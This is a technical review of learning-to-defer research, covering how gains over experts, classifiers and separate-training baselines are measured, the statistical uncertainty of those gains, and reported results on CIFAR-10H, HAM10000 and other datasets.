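# Effect sizes and statistical reliability in learning-to-defer research

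## What counts as a gain in a learning-to-defer experiment

Learning to defer is a machine-learning method for dividing decisions between a model and a human expert. For example, a hospital might have a model and a radiologist who both check chest X-rays for pneumonia, with one of them giving the diagnosis for each patient. Learning to defer trains the model together with a rule that chooses between them, to make the pair's errors as few or as minor as possible. Researchers hope that people and models make mistakes on different cases. The radiologist may also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's medical records. David Madras and colleagues introduced the modern version of the method in 2018, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave it the form that much later work builds on.

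The obvious alternative to learning to defer is to train the model for its own accuracy and add a deferral rule afterwards. Papers usually report that learning to defer beats this by a small margin, often one or two percentage points of accuracy. With margins that small, choosing a different comparison can change the result as much as using a different method.

### The system and its loss

A learning-to-defer system has three parts. The classifier *h* predicts the label of a case *x*. The deferral rule *r*, which many papers call the rejector, takes the same case and outputs 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should. The expert gives an answer *m* and does not change during training. Many experiments use a simulated expert, whose answers come from a programmed rule or from recorded human annotations.

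If *y* is the true label, the system loss is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\big]$$

Each **1**{·} equals one if the statement in the braces is true and zero otherwise, and E is the average over cases. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases it defers. The loss leaves out the model's errors on deferred cases. The whole argument for training the model and the deferral rule together depends on this omission, because the model doesn't need to be accurate on the kinds of cases it will never answer. If some errors are worse than others, or the expert's time costs money, costs replace the error counts and the loss becomes an expected cost.

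Neural networks cannot learn directly from this loss because it jumps between zero and one and has no slope for gradient-based training to follow. Researchers instead train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss or deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag's version treats "defer" as one more class beside the ordinary labels. Much of the later literature proposes better substitutes.

When every error costs the same, system accuracy is one minus the loss. Write *c* for coverage, the share of cases that the model answers itself. Then

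system accuracy = *c* × (model accuracy on kept cases) + (1 − *c*) × (expert accuracy on deferred cases).

This is only bookkeeping, but it settles a good many questions. Both accuracies on the right refer to selected cases, so neither need equal the accuracy that the model or the expert would have on everything. Subtract the model's accuracy on all cases and what remains is

gain over the model alone = (1 − *c*) × (expert accuracy − model accuracy, both on deferred cases),

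a result that Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, prove and then apply to seven deferral methods. The same subtraction for the expert gives a gain of *c* times the model's lead over the expert on the kept cases. One of their datasets is CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each with about fifty human annotations. On the tenth of the images that the best system deferred at 90% coverage, the human was 26.5 points more accurate than the model, which comes to 2.65 points for the system as a whole. Deferring every image would have added only 1.9.

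### Four comparisons

Papers report an improvement when the system beats the expert alone, the model alone, a separate-training baseline, or a system trained with an earlier deferral loss. The same system's gain can be many times larger over one of these than over another.

A gain over the expert alone matters to an organisation whose experts now do all the work. Where there are several experts, researchers have to choose which one to use as the baseline. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use the best expert in hindsight, who is harder to beat than the average expert.

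A gain over the model alone matters where the work is already automated, but it is easy to get when the expert is more accurate than the model. Even routing cases at random would produce one, since the expected accuracy lies on the straight line between the model's accuracy and the expert's. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes this line as a baseline. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) trained systems on CIFAR-10H with five human annotators as the experts. Under one earlier deferral loss, the system deferred every image and its classifier learned almost nothing, getting 11.6% of images right where guessing gets 10%. System accuracy was still 95.0%, a gain of 6.1 points over an ordinary classifier alone (88.9%).

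"The model alone" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a classifier trained by itself or the system's own classifier without deferral. Montreuil and colleagues ran a second experiment on Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest from terrain data and five pretrained models serve as the experts. Their new system reached 93.4%, half a point more than a classifier trained by itself, which reached 92.9%. But the system's own classifier would have scored 94.1% if it had answered everything. On these figures, deferral lowered the system's score by 0.7 points, and the gain came entirely from a better classifier.

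A system can come out ahead in both of these comparisons without any team training. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. Doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of cases and an algorithm on 4%. The algorithm had not been trained with the doctors in mind, and the researchers left it unchanged. They estimated how likely it and the doctors were to err on each case, and divided the photographs accordingly. Error fell to roughly 3.5%, below that of either the doctors or the algorithm alone, though some of the improvement came from having more doctors look at each of the photographs left to them.

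Later papers turned this procedure into the standard separate-training baseline. Researchers train a classifier to minimise its average error and a second model to predict whether the expert will err, then send each case to the classifier or the expert, whichever has the lower estimated chance of error. This baseline is called the confidence baseline in Mozannar and Sontag, staged learning in the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024), and the fixed approach in *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020). It has a model, an expert and a rule that weighs one against the other, and lacks only a classifier trained to take the expert into account. Of the four comparisons, therefore, only the one between this baseline and a team-trained system measures the value of team training.

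*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of how learning to defer could help. The expert is perfect in one region of the data, and outside that region a straight line separates the two classes. A linear classifier trained on all the data has to compromise between the regions and may fit neither. If the expert handles the first region and the classifier fits only the rest, the system makes no errors.

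*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) defines the value of joint training as the system loss of the best separately trained pair of classifier and deferral rule, minus the loss of the best jointly trained pair. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, this value cannot be negative, because joint training can choose the separately trained pair. It can be negative with real data, because the separately trained classifier can learn from every labelled case, whereas joint training in its plain form uses only the cases that an expert has also answered. Separate training may therefore do better where expert answers are scarce.

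The baseline also needs a good deferral rule. Otherwise, the measured gain combines the value of joint training with whatever the baseline loses by using a worse rule than its classifier would allow. Some baselines defer whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold and ignore the expert's strengths. Beating one of those may show only that modeling the expert helps, and separate training can model the expert too. Bary and colleagues run a cleaner comparison. They pair each jointly trained method with a variant that trains the classifier in the ordinary way and then tunes the deferral module.

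The last comparison, with an earlier deferral loss, sets one team-trained system against another, so it can rank losses but can't show whether team training is worthwhile. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) introduced a loss called PiCCE, which gave lower system error than two older losses in every setting of its main comparison. When Montreuil and colleagues ran PiCCE on Covertype, it scored 90.8%, two points below a plain classifier that never defers. Their own loss therefore gained 2.6 points over PiCCE, the best of the earlier losses there, but only 0.5 over the plain classifier. On CIFAR-10H with five annotators, it gained 7.1 points over the plain classifier but only 0.1 over the best earlier loss. Neither experiment includes a separate-training baseline, so the value of team training in them is unknown. Mozannar and colleagues make a more complete comparison, with the human alone, the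 classifier alone, the confidence baseline and several earlier losses in one benchmark.

### A worked example: CIFAR-10H in 2020

A single table from an experiment by Mozannar and Sontag shows how much the choice matters. They had 50,000 labelled training images without human annotations, and the 10,000 annotated images of CIFAR-10H. They randomly split the annotated images into two halves, one for training and one for testing, and repeated this ten times. Their simulated expert labels each image by drawing at random from its human annotations, and is right 95.22% of the time on average.

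For the team-trained system, they used the annotated half to learn where the expert errs, filled in predicted expert errors for the other 50,000 images, and trained on all the images with their deferral loss. For the confidence baseline, they trained a classifier on those 50,000 images and a model of the expert on the annotated half. All figures below are percentages.

| System | System accuracy | Coverage | Model accuracy on kept cases | Expert accuracy on deferred cases (recovered) |
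|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-trained | 96.29 ± 0.25 | 51.67 ± 1.46 | 99.2 ± 0.08 | about 93.2 |
| Confidence baseline | 95.09 ± 0.40 | 79.48 ± 5.93 | 96.09 ± 0.42 | about 91.2 |
| Simulated annotator alone | 95.22 | 0 | – | 95.22 |

The team-trained system gains 1.2 points over the baseline and about 1.1 over the annotator. These gains are similar only because the baseline happens to score 0.13 points below the annotator. Deferring every image to the annotator would have matched or slightly beaten the baseline. There is no row for the classifier alone, so the system's gain over it can't be calculated.

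The last column follows from the accuracy identity. For the team-trained system, the kept cases contribute 0.5167 × 99.2 = 51.26 points of the 96.29. The remaining 45.03 points come from the 48.33% of images that went to the annotator, so the annotator's accuracy on them was 45.03 / 0.4833, or about 93.2%. The same steps give 91.2% for the baseline. Mozannar and Sontag report 93.18% and 90.94% in their appendix. The small mismatch in the baseline figure is expected because the calculation here multiplies averages across splits, which is inexact when coverage varies from split to split, as it did a good deal in the baseline.

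Both figures lie below 95.22%, so both systems sent the annotator harder images than average. The identity also implies that the annotator would have been right on about 96.3% of the images the baseline kept. The baseline's model was right on 96.1% of them, so keeping them gained no accuracy. The team-trained system kept fewer images, and its model was right on 99.2% of them, while the annotator would have been right on about 97.1%.

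Of the two gains, the 1.2 points over the baseline is the one relevant to team training. I would not attribute it entirely to team training, because the team-trained classifier also learned from the 5,000 images in the annotated half, which the baseline's classifier did not use, and the team-trained system deferred to the annotator more than twice as often as the baseline did.

### Points, percentages and error bars

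A fall in error from 5% to 4% is a gain of one percentage point and a relative reduction of 20%, because a fifth of the errors have gone. The same one-point gain is a smaller relative reduction when the starting error is higher. A fall from 20% to 19%, for example, removes only 5% of the errors. In the CIFAR-10H table, error falls from 4.91% to 3.71%, which is 1.2 points or 24%. The half point that Raghu and colleagues gained over their algorithm removed an eighth of its errors. Costs have no natural unit, so relative reductions are often more convenient to report, but the percentage then depends on what the cost includes. Adding the same fixed expense to both systems shrinks the relative saving without changing the amount of money saved.

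The number after a ± sign may describe a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. If researchers repeat an experiment ten times with different random splits, they get ten different accuracies. The standard deviation describes how far individual results typically lie from their average. The standard error describes the uncertainty of that average. For independent repetitions, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of repetitions, so with ten repetitions it is about a third as large. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It extends roughly two standard errors either side of the average, and somewhat more when there are few repetitions.

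Mozannar and Sontag report such an interval for a synthetic experiment with 200 trials. The average gain over the confidence baseline was 6.39 points, with an interval from 3.71 to 9.06. This implies a standard error of about 1.4 points and a standard deviation of about 19, so the average was estimated fairly precisely even though the gain varied widely from trial to trial.

Readers of a table therefore have to know which quantity follows the ±, and NeurIPS asks authors to make this clear in its checklist. Mozannar and Sontag do not define it for their CIFAR-10H table, but standard deviations are more likely because they use them elsewhere in the paper. If we treat the ten splits and the two systems as independent, the gain of 1.2 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 if the figures are standard deviations, and about 0.3 to 2.1 if they are standard errors.

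## Reported gains in accuracy

Mozannar and Sontag found a gain of 1.2 points over separate training on CIFAR-10H, close to what they found on other image data when training images were plentiful. Gains reported elsewhere range from below zero to 24 points. Much of that range comes from researchers using different baselines.

The table below lists results from four papers: the 2020 paper that set the pattern for later experiments, a 2025 paper that tests learned deferral against a rule needing no training, and two 2026 papers that propose new deferral losses. All four are influential or recent and report results in enough detail to compare, but they are not a systematic sample, so an average of the column would mean little. For the methods of Hemmer and colleagues (2022) and Verma and colleagues (2023), the table gives only the results Bary and colleagues obtained by re-running them. It omits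 the original results of Okati and colleagues (2021), Verma and Nalisnick (2022) and Nguyen and colleagues (2025).

A positive gain means that the team-trained system did better or, in comparisons with an older loss, that the newer loss did better. Where the coverage column has two entries, the second is for the comparison system.

| Paper | Data | Expert | Compared with | Gain (points) | Stated uncertainty | Coverage (%) |
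|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | Synthetic, two groups | One, simulated | Separate training | +6.39 | 95% interval 3.71 to 9.06 | Not given |
| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | One, simulated | Separate training | +1.01 on average | None | Varies with expert |
| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 2,000 training images | One, simulated | Separate training | +7.79 | None | 36; 73 |
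| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | CIFAR-100 | One, simulated | Separate training | +1.60 on average | None | 52–85; 72–94 |
| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | CIFAR-10H | One, sampled from human annotations | Separate training | +1.20 | ±0.25 and ±0.40 for the two systems | 52; 79 |
| Bary and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10H | Many, from human annotations | Training-free rule | +0.16 to +0.40 | ±0.16 on the average of 0.29 | 0; 36–51 |
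| Bary and colleagues, 2025 | HAM10000 | Nine, simulated | Training-free rule | −0.61 to +0.14 | Standard deviations of 0.3–0.9 per system | 85–93; 61–68 |
| *When More Experts Hurt*, 2026 | CIFAR-100 | 4–20, simulated | Two older losses | +0.14 to +4.28 | None | 68–87; 65–84 |
| *When More Experts Hurt*, 2026 | ImageNet | 4–20, simulated | Two older losses | +0.33 to +24.31 | None | 88–90; 83–89 |
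| *When More Experts Hurt*, 2026 | MiceBone and Chaoyang | 2–8, human | Two older losses | −0.06 to +3.69 | None | 20–83; 13–72 |
| Montreuil and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8–32, simulated | Plain classifier | +0.8 to +1.1 | Standard deviations of 0.1–0.3 per system | 96; 100 |
| Montreuil and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10H | 5–20, partly human | Best older loss | +0.1 to +0.5 | Standard deviations of 0.3–0.6 per system | 52–53; 34–40 |
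| Montreuil and colleagues, 2026 | Covertype | Five pretrained models | Plain classifier | +0.5 | Standard deviations of 0.1 or less | 71; 100 |

### A single simulated expert

Mozannar and Sontag obtained their 6.39-point gain on artificial data designed to resemble the case where team training should help most. In each of 200 trials, they generated two groups of points in ten dimensions with random centres and spreads, and used 1,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing. The simulated expert applied the best possible rule for one of the groups. The classifier and the deferral rule were both limited to linear boundaries.

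Their loss has a setting, α, which controls how much weight the classifier's training gives to cases that the expert gets right, from none at α = 0 to full weight at α = 1. The researchers tried 0, 0.5 and 1 and reported the best, which was 0. At 0.5 and 1, the system only matched separate training. At 0, it did about as well as a comparison system trained with knowledge of which group each point belonged to (a difference of 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.71 to 2.15).

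In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues extended this idea to data on which some linear classifier and linear deferral rule, together with the expert, make no errors. Every earlier method they tested, including separate training, failed to find a good pair. They also proved that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate meaningfully below 50%, unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

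The proof converts a problem known to be hard, finding two flat boundaries from examples, into a deferral problem. A case is positive only if it lies on the positive side of both boundaries. The proof adds an expert who always answers "negative". A deferral rule that uses one boundary can send everything on its negative side to this expert, who will be right, and a classifier that uses the other boundary can handle the rest. Anyone who could efficiently find a good deferral system could therefore also efficiently find the two boundaries.

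Mozannar and colleagues offered two ways around this. One is an exact search by integer programming, which works only on datasets up to a moderately large size. The other is a new deferral loss that finds the perfect pair if one exists and the optimisation succeeds. For more flexible, non-linear models, they describe this loss only as "competitive" with earlier work. The large gains occur with simple models on suitably structured data and do not necessarily carry over to neural networks.

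In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mozannar and Sontag used a neural network and a simulated expert that always recognises the first *k* of the ten classes and guesses at random on the others. They tested every *k* from 1 to 10 and reported an average gain of 1.01 points over separate training. The average calculated from their full results is 0.99 points across all ten experts, or 1.10 without the perfect one. The gain is largest, at 1.88 points, when the expert knows six classes. It is under half a point when the expert knows only one or two, and zero when the expert knows all ten and both systems are always right.

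Those figures are for α = 0.5. At α = 1, the only value for which the researchers proved that the loss leads to the best possible system given unlimited data, the average gain falls to 0.45 points, and the system does slightly worse than separate training for three of the ten experts. A lower α makes the system more likely to defer wherever the expert is right. This suits an expert who is perfect on some classes and guesses on the rest, but few human experts fit that pattern.

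The gain also depends on what the system is compared with. With an expert who knows seven classes, the system at α = 0.5 reaches 97.1%, which is 1.6 points above separate training, 6.6 above the plain classifier, and 6.7 above Mozannar and Sontag's version of the 2018 method of Madras and colleagues, which almost never deferred to this expert. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened the plain classifier by using a smaller network and leaving out data augmentation (adding cropped or flipped copies of the training images), so it reached 90.5% where 96.2% was possible.

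The researchers did use augmentation on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The simulated expert is right 94% of the time on the classes it knows and guesses on the others. They reported an average gain of 1.60 points for experts who know between 30 and 90 classes, and described the two methods as comparable otherwise. Including the experts who know 10, 20 or all 100 classes lowers the average gain to about 1.2 points. With the expert who knew 10 classes, both systems scored slightly below the 79.3% that a plain classifier achieved without an expert.

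These two sets of results are similar enough to pool because both compare one team-trained system with the same separate-training baseline, using one simulated expert and a full training set. At α = 1, the 20 gains range from −0.35 to 2.43 points, with a median of 0.9. The median is a better guide to the usual gain in such experiments than either headline average, though these results come from a single paper and have no error bars. The team-trained system also tended to defer to the expert more often than the baseline did. Where the gain was largest, on CIFAR-100 with an expert who knew 70 classes, it deferred on 38% of images, compared with 20% for the baseline.

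The gap between team training and separate training was much wider with less training data. When Mozannar and Sontag cut the CIFAR-10 training set to 2,000 images, with an expert who knew five classes, system accuracy was 70.12% for team training and 62.33% for separate training. The difference is 7.79 points, although the paper reports 7.89. With the same expert and all 50,000 images, the difference was 0.88 points.

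The researchers attribute the small-data result to the baseline's need to train two networks where theirs trains one. The accuracy identity suggests that the baseline lost points by deferring too few images. Expert accuracy on deferred images was similar, at about 69% for the team-trained system and 71% for the baseline. But the baseline's classifier kept 73% of the images and was right on only 59% of them, while the team-trained system's classifier kept 36% and was right on 72%. The share of images the baseline kept hardly changed with the size of the training set, which suggests that its classifier was overconfident when data were scarce. If so, correcting its confidence estimates might have recovered part of the 7.8 points without any team training.

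Mozannar and Sontag also tested simulated radiologists on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it, so these gains are not comparable with points of accuracy. One simulated radiologist was always right when the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and right 70% of the time otherwise. With this radiologist, team training's best area was 0.019 to 0.042 higher than the baseline's best across five conditions. When the radiologist was right 70% of the time on every X-ray, the advantage shrank to between 0.003 and 0.010, because a deferral rule gains less from choosing which cases to defer when the expert is equally good on all of them.

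### Pools of simulated experts

A system with several experts must decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. *When More Experts Hurt* reports that adding experts makes trained systems worse under two standard losses, although the best possible system should never get worse, because it can ignore the extra experts. The first loss, cross-entropy, extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several experts. With simulated experts on the animal classes of CIFAR-100, system error under this loss rose from 18.5% with four experts to 21.1% with twenty. The second loss, one-vs-all, treats each class and each expert as a separate yes-or-no question. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, error under this loss rose from 45.8% with four simulated dog experts to 66.6% with twenty.

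The cause is easiest to see in the cross-entropy loss. For each training image, it rewards the correct class once and then every correct expert once. Classes and experts share a single set of probabilities that add up to one, so every additional expert takes some probability away from the classes. If η<sub>y</sub>(x) is the true probability that image *x* has label *y*, and Acc<sub>j</sub>(x) is the probability that expert *j* gets it right, then training pushes the system's probability for the label towards

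$$\frac{\eta_y(x)}{1+\sum_j \mathrm{Acc}_j(x)}$$

If the correct label has a true probability of 0.9 and the only other label has 0.1, then with four experts who are each right 75% of the time, the denominator is 4 and the labels' values are 0.225 and 0.025. With twenty such experts, the denominator is 16 and the values are about 0.056 and 0.006. The correct label still has the higher value, but the gap is a quarter as large, so a network trained on limited data is more likely to confuse the two.

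For each image, the new loss, PiCCE, rewards only the correct expert that the system already rates highest. The sum in the denominator becomes the probability that at least one expert is right, so the denominator cannot exceed 2. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, error under the cross-entropy version of PiCCE barely changed, from 18.3% with four experts to 18.1% with twenty.

The reported gain over the older loss therefore grew from 0.2 to 3.0 points, although PiCCE improved by only 0.2. The 24-point gain on ImageNet also came mostly from an older loss getting worse. The error of the one-vs-all loss rose by 21 points, while that of its PiCCE counterpart fell by 0.2. These results are useful for choosing between the losses, but they mostly measure the failure of the older ones. The experiments leave out post-hoc methods, which add deferral to an already trained model, on the grounds that they need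 additional training.

Montreuil and colleagues included a plain classifier in a similar test on CIFAR-10. Their 8 to 32 simulated experts were right at most about 70% of the time. Whenever a weaker expert was right, every stronger one was too, so adding experts added no useful information. The plain classifier scored 90.8–91.1%, and their new system beat it by 0.8 points with 8 or 16 experts and by 1.1 with 32. All five older losses did worse than the plain classifier. With 32 experts, the new system beat PiCCE by 6.0 points and the cross-entropy loss by 20.7.

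The new system deferred only about 4% of the images. With eight experts, deferral made it 0.9 points more accurate than its classifier alone, so the experts must have been roughly 23 points more accurate than the classifier on the deferred images. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the paper labels the detailed results as validation metrics, and the researchers also used validation data to choose the final version of each model and a weight in the new loss.

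This loss complicates the comparison between team and separate training. It gives the network one set of outputs for the classes and another for the experts. It trains the class outputs with the ordinary classification loss and trains each expert output to predict whether that expert will be right. The system then picks the class or expert with the highest estimated chance of being correct. This is almost exactly the separate-training baseline. Information about the experts can reach the classifier only through the layers that the two sets of outputs share.

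### Experts based on human annotations

In their CIFAR-10H experiment, Montreuil and colleagues trained the network on ordinary labels, froze it, and then trained only the final outputs. The classifier under their new loss therefore learned nothing from the experts, so the system is effectively a separate-training baseline. It beat the best of five older losses by 0.1 points with five or ten annotators and by 0.5 points with twenty. The standard deviations across draws of annotators were 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. Even so, the results give no evidence that joint training of the classifier helped.

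Each person who contributed to CIFAR-10H labelled about 200 of its 10,000 images, but the system in this experiment can call on any annotator, so it needs an answer from each of them for every image. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical predictions, so about 98% of the answers must be predictions rather than human labels.

*When More Experts Hurt* adds results for MiceBone and Chaoyang, two image datasets with labels from human experts. PiCCE had lower error than the corresponding older loss in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was MiceBone with two experts, where the older cross-entropy loss had lower error by 0.06 points. With eight experts, PiCCE's error was lower by 3.4 to 3.7 points on MiceBone and 1.3 to 1.5 on Chaoyang. As with simulated experts, part of this gap arose because the older losses performed worse as experts were added. On Chaoyang, the error of the cross-entropy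 version of PiCCE also rose, from 1.2% with two experts to 2.0% with eight. All these figures are averages of three trials without any measure of spread, so the smallest differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

### Learned deferral against a training-free rule

Bary and colleagues asked whether deferral needs to be learned. Their alternative applies conformal prediction to an ordinary classifier. This statistical method replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of plausible labels. The user chooses how often the set must contain the correct label, for instance 95% of the time, and the method uses a separate batch of labelled cases to work out how inclusive the sets have to be.

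If the set contains one label, the system usually accepts it. If there are several, the system asks the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. For an image that might be a cat or a dog, the record includes only past cases in which both the true label and the expert's answer were "cat" or "dog", so an expert who often confuses ships with lorries can still be the best one to ask. Adding or removing an expert requires no retraining, though the system needs a record of a new expert's past answers.

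The researchers compared this rule with the multi-expert methods of Hemmer and of Verma, training each method from scratch and also from an ordinary pre-trained classifier. They used three neural networks and five seeds. Besides CIFAR-10H, they tested on HAM10000, a set of 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven classes, with nine simulated experts whose accuracy ranged from 14% (chance level) to 80%. The figures below are percentages for ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet-161, in that order.

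| Method | CIFAR-10H accuracy | CIFAR-10H deferred | HAM10000 accuracy | HAM10000 deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 91.68 / 91.35 / 93.15 | 0 | 81.15 / 81.69 / 83.85 | 0 |
| Best expert | 98.95 | 100 | 80.58 | 100 |
| Hemmer, from scratch | 96.31 / 97.29 / 96.31 | 100 | 85.66 / 86.28 / 86.23 | 64 / 63 / 63 |
| Hemmer, pre-trained | 98.68 / 97.94 / 98.63 | 100 | 85.39 / 87.24 / 84.73 | 26 / 28 / 16 |
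| Verma, from scratch | 99.52 / 99.63 / 99.64 | 100 | 84.48 / 84.42 / 86.46 | 25 / 12 / 22 |
| Verma, pre-trained | 99.62 / 99.63 / 99.61 | 100 | 89.15 / 90.16 / 90.21 | 15 / 12 / 7 |
| Training-free rule | 99.22 / 99.47 / 99.29 | 49 / 61 / 64 | 89.58 / 90.02 / 90.82 | 39 / 37 / 32 |

On CIFAR-10H, the pre-trained Verma method was on average 0.29 points more accurate than the training-free rule. That is a large difference relative to their error rates of 0.38% and 0.67%. But all four learned methods deferred every image, so their classifiers made none of the final predictions. The Verma method beat the best single expert by choosing well among the experts, so its advantage is evidence about expert selection rather than about training a classifier to complement people. The training-free rule came close to the same accuracy while deferring only about half to two-thirds of the images.

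The ranking was different on HAM10000. The training-free rule beat the best learned method by 0.43 points with ResNet-18 and 0.61 points with DenseNet-161, but trailed it by 0.14 points with VGG-11. These margins are of the same order as the standard deviations. The rule also deferred about a third of the cases or slightly more to experts, while the pre-trained Verma method deferred 7% to 15%. A hospital short of specialists might prefer the Verma method even at slightly lower accuracy.

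Comparing the two versions of each learned method gives a rough test of joint training from scratch. On HAM10000, the pre-trained Verma method was 3.8 to 5.7 points better than the version trained from scratch. For the Hemmer method, training from scratch did better with two networks and worse with the third. The Verma comparison is not entirely fair, because the pre-trained version trained its classifier for 50 more epochs (passes through the data) after the original 50. This raised the classifier's own accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, which could account for most of the difference.

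The CIFAR-10H experiment may favour the training-free rule, which assumes that an expert's skill depends only on the class of the image. The learned methods needed an answer from every expert on all 50,000 training images. No such answers existed, so Bary and colleagues generated them from records of how often people confuse each pair of classes. As a result, an expert in the generated data is no more likely to err on a blurred cat than on a clear one. Learned methods can in principle detect how an expert's skill varies within a class, but these training data contained no such variation.

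The main practical advantage of the rule is that it needs few expert labels. It used 1,500 per expert on CIFAR-10H and 840 on HAM10000, where the learned methods used 50,000 and 8,000. To find out how many labels learned deferral needs before it wins, the researchers trained the Verma method on between 2,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10H labels per expert. For each seed and number of labels *n*, they subtracted the accuracy of the training-free rule with the same seed. They then fitted a curve to these differences. With *L* for the base-2 logarithm of *n*, it is

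$$\text{lead}=a+bL+cL^2+\text{seed shift}+\text{noise}$$

Here *a*, *b* and *c* describe how the learned method's lead changes with the number of labels, and all results from one seed share a seed shift. The squared term lets the curve flatten as accuracy approaches 100%. This is called a mixed-effects regression because it estimates a common trend while allowing for differences between seeds.

By this estimate, the pre-trained Verma method needs between 11,407 and 17,678 labels per expert to beat the rule reliably. The version trained from scratch needs between 17,196 and 25,879. The paper's headline claim that the rule cuts the number of expert labels by up to 91.3% is based on comparing 1,500 labels with 17,196, the lower figure for the weaker version. Compared with the lower figure for the pre-trained version, the reduction is about 87%. Few organisations could ask each expert to label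 more than 11,000 cases before the system is used.

### Other models as experts

An expert can also be another model, often a larger and more expensive one. In the Covertype experiment by Montreuil and colleagues, the system was 93.4% accurate, while its own classifier alone was 94.1% accurate. The system deferred about 29% of cases, so the models it chose must have been about 2.4 points less accurate on those cases than its classifier would have been. One possible reason is that the system compares its classifier with the highest of five uncertain estimates, which is likely to be an overestimate. A correct prediction was usually available among the five models. The best model was right on 84.8% of the validation cases, but in 94.6% of them at least one of the five was right.

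*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* presents a way to improve the deferral rule without changing the model. The method learns a score that is high for cases resembling those the model handles well and low for cases resembling those the expert handles well. The system defers the cases with the lowest scores, and the user can change how many without retraining. The experiments, on CIFAR-100 and several sets of medical images, pair a small image classifier with another network, usually larger, as the expert. The paper reports accuracy at every deferral rate over 11 runs but gives no single figure for the gain.

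The new method and four alternatives performed similarly on clean data, but their results differed when the researchers added wrong labels, made some classes rare, or gave the expert fewer examples outside its speciality. Deferring whenever the small model was unsure did very badly in a test with a specialist expert on images of skin lesions, because this rule ignores what the expert knows. A rule that predicts whether the expert will be right where the model is wrong did better than the new method in that test, but failed with a specialist on images of tissue samples.

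## Reported reductions in cost and their dependence on model capacity

System accuracy counts every error equally and ignores the expert's time. Some studies instead measure cost, adding a penalty for each query to the expert or weighting one kind of error more heavily than another. On these measures, the reported effect of team training ranges from a slight increase in cost to a 73% reduction. The largest reductions come from very simple models, which fits an argument that team training matters most when a model is too limited to learn the whole task.

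### Pricing errors and queries

A common score adds a fixed price for each deferred case to the error rate. With *k* for the price and *c* for coverage,

$$\text{cost per case}=\text{error rate}+k\,(1-c)$$

Cost is measured in errors. At a query cost of *k* = 0.1, ten queries cost as much as one error, so deferring a case is worthwhile only if the expert is at least ten percentage points more likely than the model to get it right. A system that defers 30% of cases and errs on 5% of all cases has a cost of 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 per case.

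Errors can also differ in cost. A bank usually loses more by accepting a fraudulent application (a false negative) than by turning away an honest customer (a false positive). Suppose a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.1. A system that misses fraud in 1% of cases and raises false alarms in 10% costs 0.020 per case. Another that misses fraud in 0.5% and raises false alarms in 14% costs less, 0.019 per case, even though it makes more errors.

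The percentage saved also depends on the query cost, *k*. Suppose that separate training gives an error rate of 4% and team training gives 3%, and that both systems defer 40% of cases. Team training then saves 0.01 per case at any *k*. At *k* = 0, the cost per case falls from 0.04 to 0.03, a reduction of 25%. At *k* = 0.2, it falls from 0.12 to 0.11, a reduction of about 8%. The average of the two percentages is 16.7%, but the combined saving is only 12.5% of the combined baseline cost. Averaging percentages over a range of query costs gives extra weight to those at which the baseline cost is already low.

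### Galaxies and lymph nodes

The 73% figure comes from *Learning to Complement Humans*, in which Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar compared joint training with fixed (separate) training on two system designs.

The discriminative design has a classifier and a second network that outputs a number *q* between 0 and 1, which sets how much the system relies on the human. During joint training, the system's prediction is a weighted average of the human's answer, with weight *q*, and the classifier's, with weight 1 − *q*. The loss measures the error of this average and adds a penalty *kq* for querying the human. When *q* is close to 1, the classifier's output barely affects the loss, so training improves the classifier mainly on cases where *q* is lower.

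The value-of-information design uses three networks to estimate the correct label from the case alone, the human's likely answer, and the correct label once the human has answered. The system asks for the human's answer if it expects the answer to improve its decision by more than the cost of asking. Unlike in ordinary learning to defer, the system treats the human's answer as evidence and can overrule it. Fixed training fits each network to its own target, while joint training adjusts all three to reduce the team's cost.

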